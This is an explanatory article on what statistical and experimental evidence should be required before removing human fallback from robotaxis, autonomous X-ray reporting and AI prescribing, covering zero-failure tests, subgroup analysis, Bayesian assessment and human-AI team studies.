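# What Evidence Should Be Required Before Removing Human Fallback from an Automated System

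## What the human fallback does and what its removal has to prove

A human fallback is a person whose job is to notice when an automated system fails, or to take over from it. Examples include the safety driver in a self-driving car, the radiologist who reads an X-ray that software has already sorted, and the physician who signs a prescription that a program drafted. These people can catch a machine's mistake before it leads to a crash or a missed tumour. Companies, hospitals and regulators have begun to remove them, which raises the question of what they should have to show first.

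On 2 December 2026, Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai controls, began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel. The same cars had joined the Uber app in March with a human in the driver's seat, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) notes that the safety monitors in Motional's earlier cars could take control at any moment. Cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, do not even have a steering wheel. US regulators cleared them in July for paid rides, subject to state and local approval, as Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*.

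The company Oxipit sells ChestLink, a program that reports some chest X-rays as normal with no radiologist involved. It received the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK for now because rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). In Utah, an app from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor, at first with a physician approving each prescription and later without, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

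### Terms

A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions, people and tasks it is approved for. Motional's domain includes pick-up points on the Las Vegas Strip, downtown and at one shopping district, but not the airport. Nolla's includes adults and creams, but not pills or severe acne. ChestLink's domain is more unusual because the software decides film by film what falls within it. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a program that reports only the films it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to the hospital's radiologist. The radiologist therefore reviews the films the software is unsure about, but not those it wrongly rates as normal with high confidence.

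A subgroup is an identifiable part of the people or situations a system encounters, such as patients over 80 or cyclists. A rare condition is a situation so infrequent that ordinary testing yields few or no examples of it, such as a power line lying across the road. The two require different evidence, because testers can seek out more X-rays of patients over 80 but cannot rely on waiting for power lines to fall. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. A hospital can cause such a shift overnight by buying a new X-ray machine.

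The human benchmark is the measured performance of people doing the same task as the system in the same conditions. For Motional's cars, it would be the crash rate of people driving on those Las Vegas streets, not the rate for American drivers in general, whose miles include rural highways and icy roads. Nash and colleagues propose that an autonomous X-ray tool should prove non-inferior (no worse by more than a small agreed margin) to the reporting standards of the Royal College of Radiologists, which describe what a competent human reporter should manage. A written standard is convenient, but it is not quite a measured benchmark, since actual reporters may fall short of it or do better.

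Sensitivity is the share of cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Developers can usually trade one for the other by moving the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which a threshold chosen for autonomous reporting gave sensitivities above 99%, with specificities of only 28% to 67%. In an invented set of 1,000 films, 100 of which show disease, software with 99% sensitivity would wrongly clear one diseased film. It would also clear 252 of the 900 healthy films at 28% specificity, or 603 at 67%, and leave the rest for the radiologist. The number of patients harmed by false reassurance therefore depends on sensitivity, while specificity mostly affects how much work the software saves.

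AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). With an AUROC of 0.9, a randomly chosen diseased film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one nine times in ten. AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to run the software at one of them. At the chosen threshold, two models with the same AUROC can miss quite different numbers of cancers, so a high AUROC is weak evidence for removing human readers.

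### What the person does

People stand behind automated systems in several ways, and "human oversight" can mean any of them.

Sometimes no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The British radiologist's signature and the Utah physician's approval for Nolla's first 100 patients both work this way. Approval can stop any error that the approver notices, but it takes a person's time on every case.

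A supervisor, by contrast, lets the system act by default and steps in when something looks wrong. Uber and the British company Wayve run a robotaxi trial in London this way, with a licensed driver in every car. After hours in which nothing happened, the supervisor may have a second or two to notice a problem and act. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point that automation deprives operators in this role of practice while leaving them the hardest exceptions.

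Remote assistants respond to a vehicle's requests for help but don't drive it. They can support driverless operation, in which no human is at the wheel (Waymo calls this "rider-only"). But an assistant who waits for requests can help only with problems the vehicle's software has detected, and will receive no request if the software misclassifies a child as a shadow.

A physician who audits last week's prescriptions cannot stop any of them from going out, though the audit may catch a bad one in time to change the treatment and can expose a pattern of errors. When Nolla's pilot in Utah moves from approval to auditing, individual patients lose the fallback, even though the programme's description still includes a doctor.

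Real arrangements don't always fit one of these categories. A public clinic in Singapore began running chest X-rays through an AI tool in January 2025. If the tool rates a film as normal, the patient's own doctor can look at it and act at once, and a radiologist reports it by the following day. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a qualitative study of the programme, says that doctors who feel unsure can ask a radiologist to read the film early. If the doctor has already sent the patient home, the radiologist acts as an auditor rather than a gatekeeper, but still checks every film.

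Besides catching errors, a radiologist brings in information from outside the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Software could correctly call that X-ray normal and the patient could still come to harm. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave identical records inside a system but call for different verdicts, no monitor that reads only those records can get both right, and adding more monitors of the same kind does not help. The missing information has to come from outside those records. A person need not supply it at the moment of decision, since a hospital could feed the patient's history to the software, but somebody has to check that it is supplied.

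The person's routine work also produces data on the machine's mistakes, because each human reading can be compared with the software's. And the person is responsible for the result. Makers of radiology software typically write in their instructions that the professional using it is responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply when no professional looked at the image. Legislators or courts have to decide who is responsible in that case, because test results can't settle it.

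### Better than a human, or better than the human and the system together

Anyone who removes a human fallback is claiming that the system alone will perform at least as well as the present arrangement, throughout its operating domain, for as long as it runs. A study can support one part of this claim, such as the comparison with the present arrangement, without showing that the result holds across the whole domain or will last.

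A hospital where a radiologist and software work together needs to compare the software alone with the pair before dropping the radiologist, because the pair is what it would give up. Developers often compare a system with a human working alone instead. That comparison helps the hospital decide whether the software is any good, but not whether to drop the radiologist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 100 patients with cancer, the radiologist alone misses 10 and the software alone misses 8. If the hospital calls back every patient whom either one flags, the pair misses only the cancers that both miss. If their errors are independent, that is 100 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8 cancers, so removing the radiologist would lead to about 7 more missed cancers. If the software's 8 misses are all among the radiologist's 10, the pair misses 8, and removing the radiologist would lead to no more missed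 cancers. The effect of removing the radiologist therefore depends on how often both miss the same cancers, not just on their separate miss rates.

The example makes the pair look slightly better than it is. Two readers who can each raise an alarm also raise more false alarms. If the radiologist can overrule the software and keeps dismissing correct alarms, the pair can do worse than the software alone, and removing the radiologist would help. Nobody can tell from their separate scores which of these happens in practice, so someone has to observe the two working together.

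Most evidence from before a removal is also hard to interpret, because developers gather it with the human present. If a supervised robotaxi covers 100,000 miles without a crash, that shows what the car and its monitor can do together. To assess the car alone, the company must count the monitor's interventions and estimate what would have happened without them. Modern Robotics & A.I. pointed out that on the day Motional's monitors left, there was not yet any independent record of the company's driverless rides in the city.

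Another argument for removal does not involve the pair at all. Nash and colleagues give an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK that have waited more than 30 days for a report, and Nolla's chief executive speaks of patients who would otherwise go without care. If nobody will read a film for a month, the fair comparison is between the software and a month's delay, and software somewhat worse than a radiologist might still do good. This argument would be hard to dismiss where the shortage is real, but it gives no reason to withdraw the radiologist from a hospital where one reads every film the same day.

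### Average against subgroup

An average weights each group by its size, so a small group can do very badly without changing the average much. In the invented figures below, humans make errors in 4% of cases for every patient group, and one group makes up 2% of all cases.

| | Cases | Errors by humans | Errors by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 240 (12%) |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 3,920 (4%) | 1,960 (2%) |
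| All cases | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 2,200 (2.2%) |

The system cuts total errors by 45% and triples them in the small group. In symbols, if the group's share of cases is $w$, the overall change in the error rate is

$$\Delta = (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{rest}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{group}}$$

Here $w$ is 0.02. The error rate falls by 2 percentage points for the rest and rises by 8 for the group, so the overall rate falls by 1.8 points. The group's weight is so small that the system could fail on all 2,000 of the group's cases and still make fewer errors overall than the humans, 3,960 against 4,000.

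People will disagree about whether 1,960 fewer errors elsewhere justify 160 extra errors in one group, but they can debate it only if somebody has counted that group's errors separately. The count may also reveal a way to avoid the trade-off. If staff can recognise members of the group before the decision, they can send those 2,000 cases to a human and leave the rest to the system. That would produce 2,040 errors in total, fewer than humans or the system would make alone.

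Averages mislead in a different way when a system works through a chain of steps, as a coding agent does. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps such a system may take between outside checks. If each step is correct with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier ones were, then $L$ steps in a row are all correct with probability at least $p^L$. If $p$ is 0.95 and the whole run must have at least a 50% chance of being correct, the system may take at most 13 steps between checks. This calculation requires every step to meet the 95% minimum, and an average of 95% is not enough. If twelve steps never fail and one succeeds 35% of the time, the average is still 95%, but the whole run is correct only 35% of the time.

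Success on hard cases is less reassuring about easy ones when the worker is an AI system than when it is a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the general-purpose systems of early 2026 as "jagged", excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A tester who samples only the cases that people find hard may therefore miss failures on cases that people find easy.

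### After the update

A test result applies to one version of a system in one set of surroundings, and both change. Motional had been testing cars with Uber in Las Vegas since 2022, but it later replaced its software with a single AI model that handles everything from sensing the road to steering. Miles driven with the old software are weak evidence about the new model. Hyundai also expects the service area to grow, and each added district may include streets that earlier tests didn't cover. Regulators can at least limit how many vehicles a new fault would affect. Zoox, for example, may deploy no more than 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years.

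Medical software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Nash and colleagues attribute such drift to changes in the patient population, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards. Hospitals ordinarily find errors in X-ray reports by comparing one reading with another, which they can't do once no radiologist reads the films. Nash and colleagues suggest sending radiologists a random selection of the films the software labels normal, because they expect adverse event reports to reveal too few problems.

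Removing human fallback can also erode the skills needed to restore it. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only abnormal films may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and that trainees may never properly acquire it. If a hospital finds a fault in its software years later and calls its radiologists back, they could be less able to do the job than when they stopped.

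## How much testing can prove: the statistics of rare failures and many subgroups

The most obvious evidence that a system can do without its human fallback is a test in which it makes few or no mistakes. How much such a test proves depends on how rare mistakes must be and how many groups of people or situations the claim must cover.

### A test with no failures

Suppose software reads the X-rays of $n$ patients who all have a certain disease, and detects it in every one. Its true miss rate, $p$, may still be above zero. For example, a program that misses one case in 200 will, more often than not, read 100 cases without a miss. If the cases are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't change the chance of a miss on another, the program reads each X-ray correctly with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$.

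Testers who want 95% confidence reject every value of $p$ that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system has no misses in 300 test cases, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. The exact formula, $n = \ln 0.05/\ln 0.99$, gives 298.1, so testers need 299 cases with no miss.

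The 95% describes the test rather than the software. If testers put many programs with a true miss rate of 1% through it, about 5% of them would pass by luck. The chance that a program which passed is good enough also depends on how good such programs usually are, so it may not be 95%. Some tests use a different confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, has a worked example at 67% confidence. That level requires a little over a third of the distance needed for 95%.

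A good program can easily fail this test. A program with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. Testers can allow for a miss by planning a larger test, since 473 cases with at most one miss support the same claim, but they have to choose the number of cases and allowed misses beforehand. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a test after it has failed gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If testers repeat the 299-case test once after a failure, a program with a 1% miss rate has an almost 10% chance of passing, up from 5%.

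The choice of human benchmark also changes how many cases the test needs. In the invented example of the radiologist and the software, the radiologist alone missed 10% of cancers and the pair, if their errors were independent, missed 0.8%. It takes 29 cancers without a miss to show that the software is no worse than the radiologist alone, and 373 to show that it is no worse than the pair.

Collecting the cases is often the hard part. If 1 in 1,000 patients has the condition, a hospital must screen about 299,000 people to find 299 cases. To find 299 cases in a group that makes up 2% of its patients, it must screen about 15 million. Researchers usually avoid this by taking known cases from archives, which is much cheaper, but archives leave out cancers that every reader overlooked, and the software may overlook those too.

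### Miles and flight hours

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the US research institute RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far a company's cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

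Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its fatal crash rate to within 20%, and how far to show that this rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. The second calculation requires 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
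|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show a rate no worse than human drivers' | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. It is 215 billion miles if they lower the death rate by 5%. If they halve the death rate, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, though this figure is rough because it is based on so few deaths.

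Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo alone passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, so 275 million miles is now within reach of one company, but 11 billion is not. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks and that widespread deployment would be the true test. The evidence on deaths therefore arrives mostly after the decision to remove safety drivers. Injury and crash rates can be measured much sooner, but a car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers without having fewer fatal ones.

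Kalra and Paddock considered even these distances optimistic, because the calculations treated the human death rate as known exactly. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. People also fail to report many injuries and crashes. If the human rate is itself an estimate, the comparison needs still more miles.

Aviation is far stricter, requiring critical systems in civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years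 for one aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one fatality in 3.7 million hours, so the aviation requirement is about 270 times stricter than matching them.

Also in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one failure if they tested a single unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 units at once.

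They also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Programmers fix each fault as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to predict the rate after further fixes. In one program from an earlier experiment, six fixes cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. The shortcut fails because programmers remove the frequent faults early, and the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

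Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a month in service and testers can run ten a second, they could gather the evidence in about 16 days. Software that reads X-rays can also process test cases quickly, running through an archive overnight, but its testers run short of cases with a known true diagnosis.

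Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is therefore only 50%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must already have seen a billion of them.

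Evidence about how a company builds its software helps less than one might hope. By a similar calculation, if ten earlier projects that used the same method all met their targets, the probability that the next one does is 11/12. The remaining 1-in-12 chance of missing the target is high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a later paper by the same two researchers, maintains their basic message but denies that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For a diagnostic program with a target of 1%, a few hundred cases may be enough.

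### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a car before they road-test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They state how probable each failure rate seems before the test (the prior), then update those probabilities with the results. But when a test produces few failures or none, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior, and people who specify a full prior curve usually include assumptions that go beyond what they know.

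Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief rather than a full prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for driverless cars, partly as a reply to the RAND calculation. The assessor might state, for example, "I am 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable result.

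Let $\theta$ be the starting confidence that the car's failure rate is at most some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the rate the company has to show. After $n$ miles without a failure, the worst case has only two possibilities: either the car just meets the goal, or it is just worse than $p$. The confidence that the rate is below $p$ is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

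The good car is slightly more likely than the bad one to drive a clean mile, so each clean mile raises the confidence. If $p$ is the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ is 100 times lower, the miles needed to reach 95% confidence are as follows:

| Starting confidence in the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

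A company that can justify 90% starting confidence can skip three quarters of the 275 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise suggests that the method could make testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. But the last row shows how heavily the required mileage depends on the starting confidence. A company that is already 95% sure need not drive at all, so any dispute about safety would be about where that figure came from.

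The saving also depends on having no deaths during the test. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can be perfect, since a tyre may burst, and suggest a floor of perhaps one death in $10^{15}$ miles. With that floor and 90% starting confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because, after a death, the good possibility in the worst case is an almost perfect car, which would hardly ever have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence against it.

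Zhao and colleagues propose drawing the starting confidence from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car when the main software fails. Engineers can check such a subsystem by conventional methods, then ask how many similar subsystems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of faults. This is reasonable in principle, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such records, not even of how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning knowledge of earlier systems into a prior. Until one exists, they recommend that testers treat all failure rates as equally likely, which gives up the reduction in testing that such a prior would allow.

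The method also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that one mile's result does not affect another's. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, and the calculation is cautious only within the statistical model the assessor chose. They cite earlier work in which small departures from independence greatly changed the results.

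### Better in every subgroup

All these calculations concern one failure rate, but a claim that a system is better than the human benchmark everywhere it will operate involves a failure rate for each subgroup. The claim is false if the system is worse in even one subgroup. Testers therefore examine each subgroup separately, start from the assumption that the system is worse there, and accept the overall claim only if the evidence overturns that assumption in every subgroup. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

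Researchers who run many tests normally have to correct for the added chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect in any of 20 independent subgroups, and they test each at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. An intersection-union test needs no such correction, because testers approve the system only if the result is favourable in every subgroup. Suppose the system is worse for patients over 80. To approve it wrongly, the testers would have to get a falsely favourable result in that subgroup, which happens at most 5% of the time. The risk of wrong approval therefore stays at or below 5% however many subgroups they test.

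The requirement makes it hard for good systems to pass. Suppose a system is truly better in all 20 subgroups, and each test has 90% power to show it. If the tests are independent, all 20 succeed with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

The testers would reject 88% of systems that are better in every subgroup. To accept 90% of them, the testers need 99.5% power in each test, which takes roughly twice as many cases per subgroup. If the subgroups have similar error rates and similar improvements, the whole study needs about 40 times as many cases as a single test of the average at 90% power.

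The problem is worse for zero-failure tests. Requiring 299 clean cases in each of 20 subgroups means 5,980 cases without a miss. Software with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would pass about once in 400 attempts.

Real subgroups overlap, so their results tend to rise and fall together. For example, a patient over 80 may also have been X-rayed on an old scanner. The chance that all tests succeed is therefore usually somewhat higher than the product of their separate chances. But the number of subgroups grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Five age bands, two sexes and four scanner types make 40 subgroups, some of which may contain hardly any patients.

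Testers can also aim to show only that the system is no worse than humans by more than a small margin, instead of showing that it is better. Suppose humans make errors in 4% of cases and the system in 2%. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives roughly 430 cases for a 90% chance of showing that the system's rate is below 4%, but only about 190 for showing that it is below 5%. Testers cannot use statistics to decide whether an extra percentage point of errors is tolerable in a given subgroup.

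A developer has an interest in naming few subgroups, because each one adds a way to fail. Someone else should therefore choose the subgroups, before seeing the results. A developer's report of "no significant difference" in a subgroup of 20 patients does not meet the test, because the developer would probably get that result even if the system were much worse.

### Borrowing from the other groups

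Hierarchical models offer a partial remedy for small subgroups. They treat the groups as different but related, and estimate each group's rate as a compromise between its own record and the average:

$$\text{estimate} = Z\times\text{own rate} + (1-Z)\times\text{average rate}.$$

The weight $Z$ lies between 0 and 1. It increases with the amount of data from the group and with how much the groups really differ. A group with little data therefore gets an estimate close to the average.

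*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 crashes involving Waymo cars in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The paper was meant to help insurers set prices, but a regulator faces the same problem in a city where few driverless cars have run. The average rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

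| City | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it can also hide a possible problem, as it does in Austin. The city had the highest crash rate of the four, yet after pooling it looks the same as Los Angeles. If crashes were independent, a true rate of 6.12 would produce about 45 crashes over Austin's miles, and hardly ever the 74 that occurred. Jang gives Austin so little weight because crash rates within cities varied widely between software versions and quarters, which makes the 74 crashes weaker evidence than they would be if crashes were independent. The mileage is also uncertain. Jang divided it among the cities according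 to their shares of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, which would understate the miles, and so overstate the crash rate, of any city where driving had recently grown faster than elsewhere. Austin's high rate may therefore reflect real danger, bad luck or an error in the mileage.

Treating all four cities as one would be worse. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the others, models that let crash rates differ by city did far better than a model with a single rate. But these models give only imprecise estimates for a city with no record of its own. For Miami, Jang's 95% range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold spread.

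Pooled estimates suit an insurer, who can balance an underpriced city against an overpriced one. They are much weaker grounds for removing the human fallback from a particular group, because pooling relies on the group resembling the rest, which is part of what a regulator needs to find out. Pooling also removes the intersection-union test's 5% limit on wrong approvals, because good results elsewhere can outweigh bad ones in the group itself. A regulator who uses pooled estimates should at least see each group's own count beside the pooled figure.

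### One program in every car

Human drivers make mostly separate mistakes, but robotaxis running the same software tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the situation that triggers it. A large test can therefore provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for 299 days without a failure. If failures are independent, that is 299,000 trials, and the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000 per car per day. But if the danger is something that reaches every car at once, such as a faulty map update or the first snow of the winter, there have been only 299 trials, one for each day. The test then shows only that such days make up less than about 1% of the total, and any one of them could affect all 1,000 cars.

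The same problem weakens Kalra's six weeks of testing with 10,000 cars. The fleet would cover the miles, but in a single season and with much of the driving on the same streets. A system whose failures come in runs also needs more testing than one with the same number of scattered failures, according to the calculations in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

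When one program fails, a second program is more likely to fail too, because some inputs are hard for both. Engineers have long had separate teams write two versions of the same software, hoping that one would work when the other failed. If the versions failed independently, two mediocre programs would make one excellent system. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which extra versions helped, but much less than independence would imply. A company that replaces its safety driver with a monitoring program therefore has to measure how often the two programs fail together.

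### New versions and new places

A software update can reset the count of clean miles. Under the procedure Betschinske and colleagues describe, a company that modifies a car after a failure must restart the test. This is hard on companies that improve their cars, but a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed. A company that issued new software every month and wanted 275 million clean miles on each version would need about 15,000 cars driving round the clock.

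Zhao and colleagues suggest a way to keep some of the old evidence when the main driving software changes. If a simple safety subsystem stays the same and catches most dangerous failures, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant. They call this a first approximation because the new software may fail in ways the subsystem was not built to catch. For a major change, such as retrained software or a move to another country, they treat the old and new failure rates as separate but related, and the assessor has to justify how closely related they are.

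The test must also resemble the intended use. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's failure rate in one setting into its rate in another. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots. Most could pass a difficult test and then fail an easier version of it. Most could also complete a manoeuvre from its starting point but fail when the test began partway through. Testers therefore cannot assume that an autopilot that passes one test will handle similar situations.

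Choosing dangerous roads for tests would produce failures sooner, and testers could correct for that choice by weighting each result by how common its conditions are in normal use. Statisticians routinely do this in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published case of it in road tests, where weather, traffic and road layout combine in too many ways to weight with confidence. They reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, and none could fully replace it.

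Simulation can supply billions of miles cheaply, but Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that large simulated tests shift the doubt from the number of trials to other assumptions. Confidence then depends on whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong is correct, and more simulated miles will not reveal an error in either.

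## Experiments on what the human adds or takes away

A company thinking of removing its human fallback needs to know how often the system fails and how many of those failures a person would have caught. More test cases, on the road or in a simulator, can show the first but not the second.

### The joint failure rate

Let $s$ be the share of cases in which the system alone would fail. Let $m$ be the chance that the person misses such a failure or notices it too late, and $w$ the chance that the person wrongly overrides the system when it is right. Together they fail at a rate of

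$$J = s\,m + (1-s)\,w.$$

The first term counts the failures the person misses, and the second counts the errors the person introduces. The fallback is worth having only if $J$ is smaller than $s$, meaning the person catches more errors than they cause.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of a system's failures and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions. If the system fails in 10% of cases, adding the reviewer cuts the failure rate to 2.9% (2% from missed failures plus 0.9% from wrong overrides). If a better system fails in only 1% of cases, adding the same reviewer raises the failure rate to about 1.2% (0.2% plus 0.99%). As a system improves, the reviewer has fewer failures to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly override.

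The chance $m$ is not the person's ordinary error rate, because the person and the system may tend to miss the same cases.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. A safety driver who brakes needlessly five times and prevents one collision with a cyclist has introduced more errors than they caught, but few people would prefer that the driver had not been there. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each kind of harm separately.

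Some models leave out the chance that a check spoils a correct result. Li and colleagues do this when they calculate how often to check an AI agent's work. In their example, an agent takes 100 steps with a check every 13 steps, and each check corrects 99% of wrong results. The risk that at least one check leaves an error behind is then at most 3.8%. If each check also spoiled 1% of correct results, the same calculation would give 7.7%.

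### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. The interface and participant pool stayed the same across tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement made the AI's results worse. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

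Those scores do not show how many of the AI's errors people caught. The table gives one split that would fit them.

| Per 100 items | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by people alone | 45 | 19 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 27 | 27 |
| AI errors that people correct (invented) | 9 | 20 |
| Correct AI answers that people spoil (invented) | 13 | 3 |
| Errors by people and AI together | 31 | 10 |

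People must have turned at least 4 of the AI's correct answers into wrong ones per 100 reviews, and corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

To find out how general this is, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The team put all the results on one scale, Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive $g$ means the combination did better.

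| People and AI together, compared with | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
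| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row matters most for removal, since nobody is likely to propose removing a person who outperforms the system. When the AI was stronger than the person, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone.

That is evidence against keeping a human by default, but it covers only some kinds of fallback. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. A safety driver, who lets the car act and intervenes a few times a day, does a different job. Many participants were students or online workers, and the experiments measured things like average accuracy, which is weak evidence about rare and serious errors. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of the results at any one hospital.

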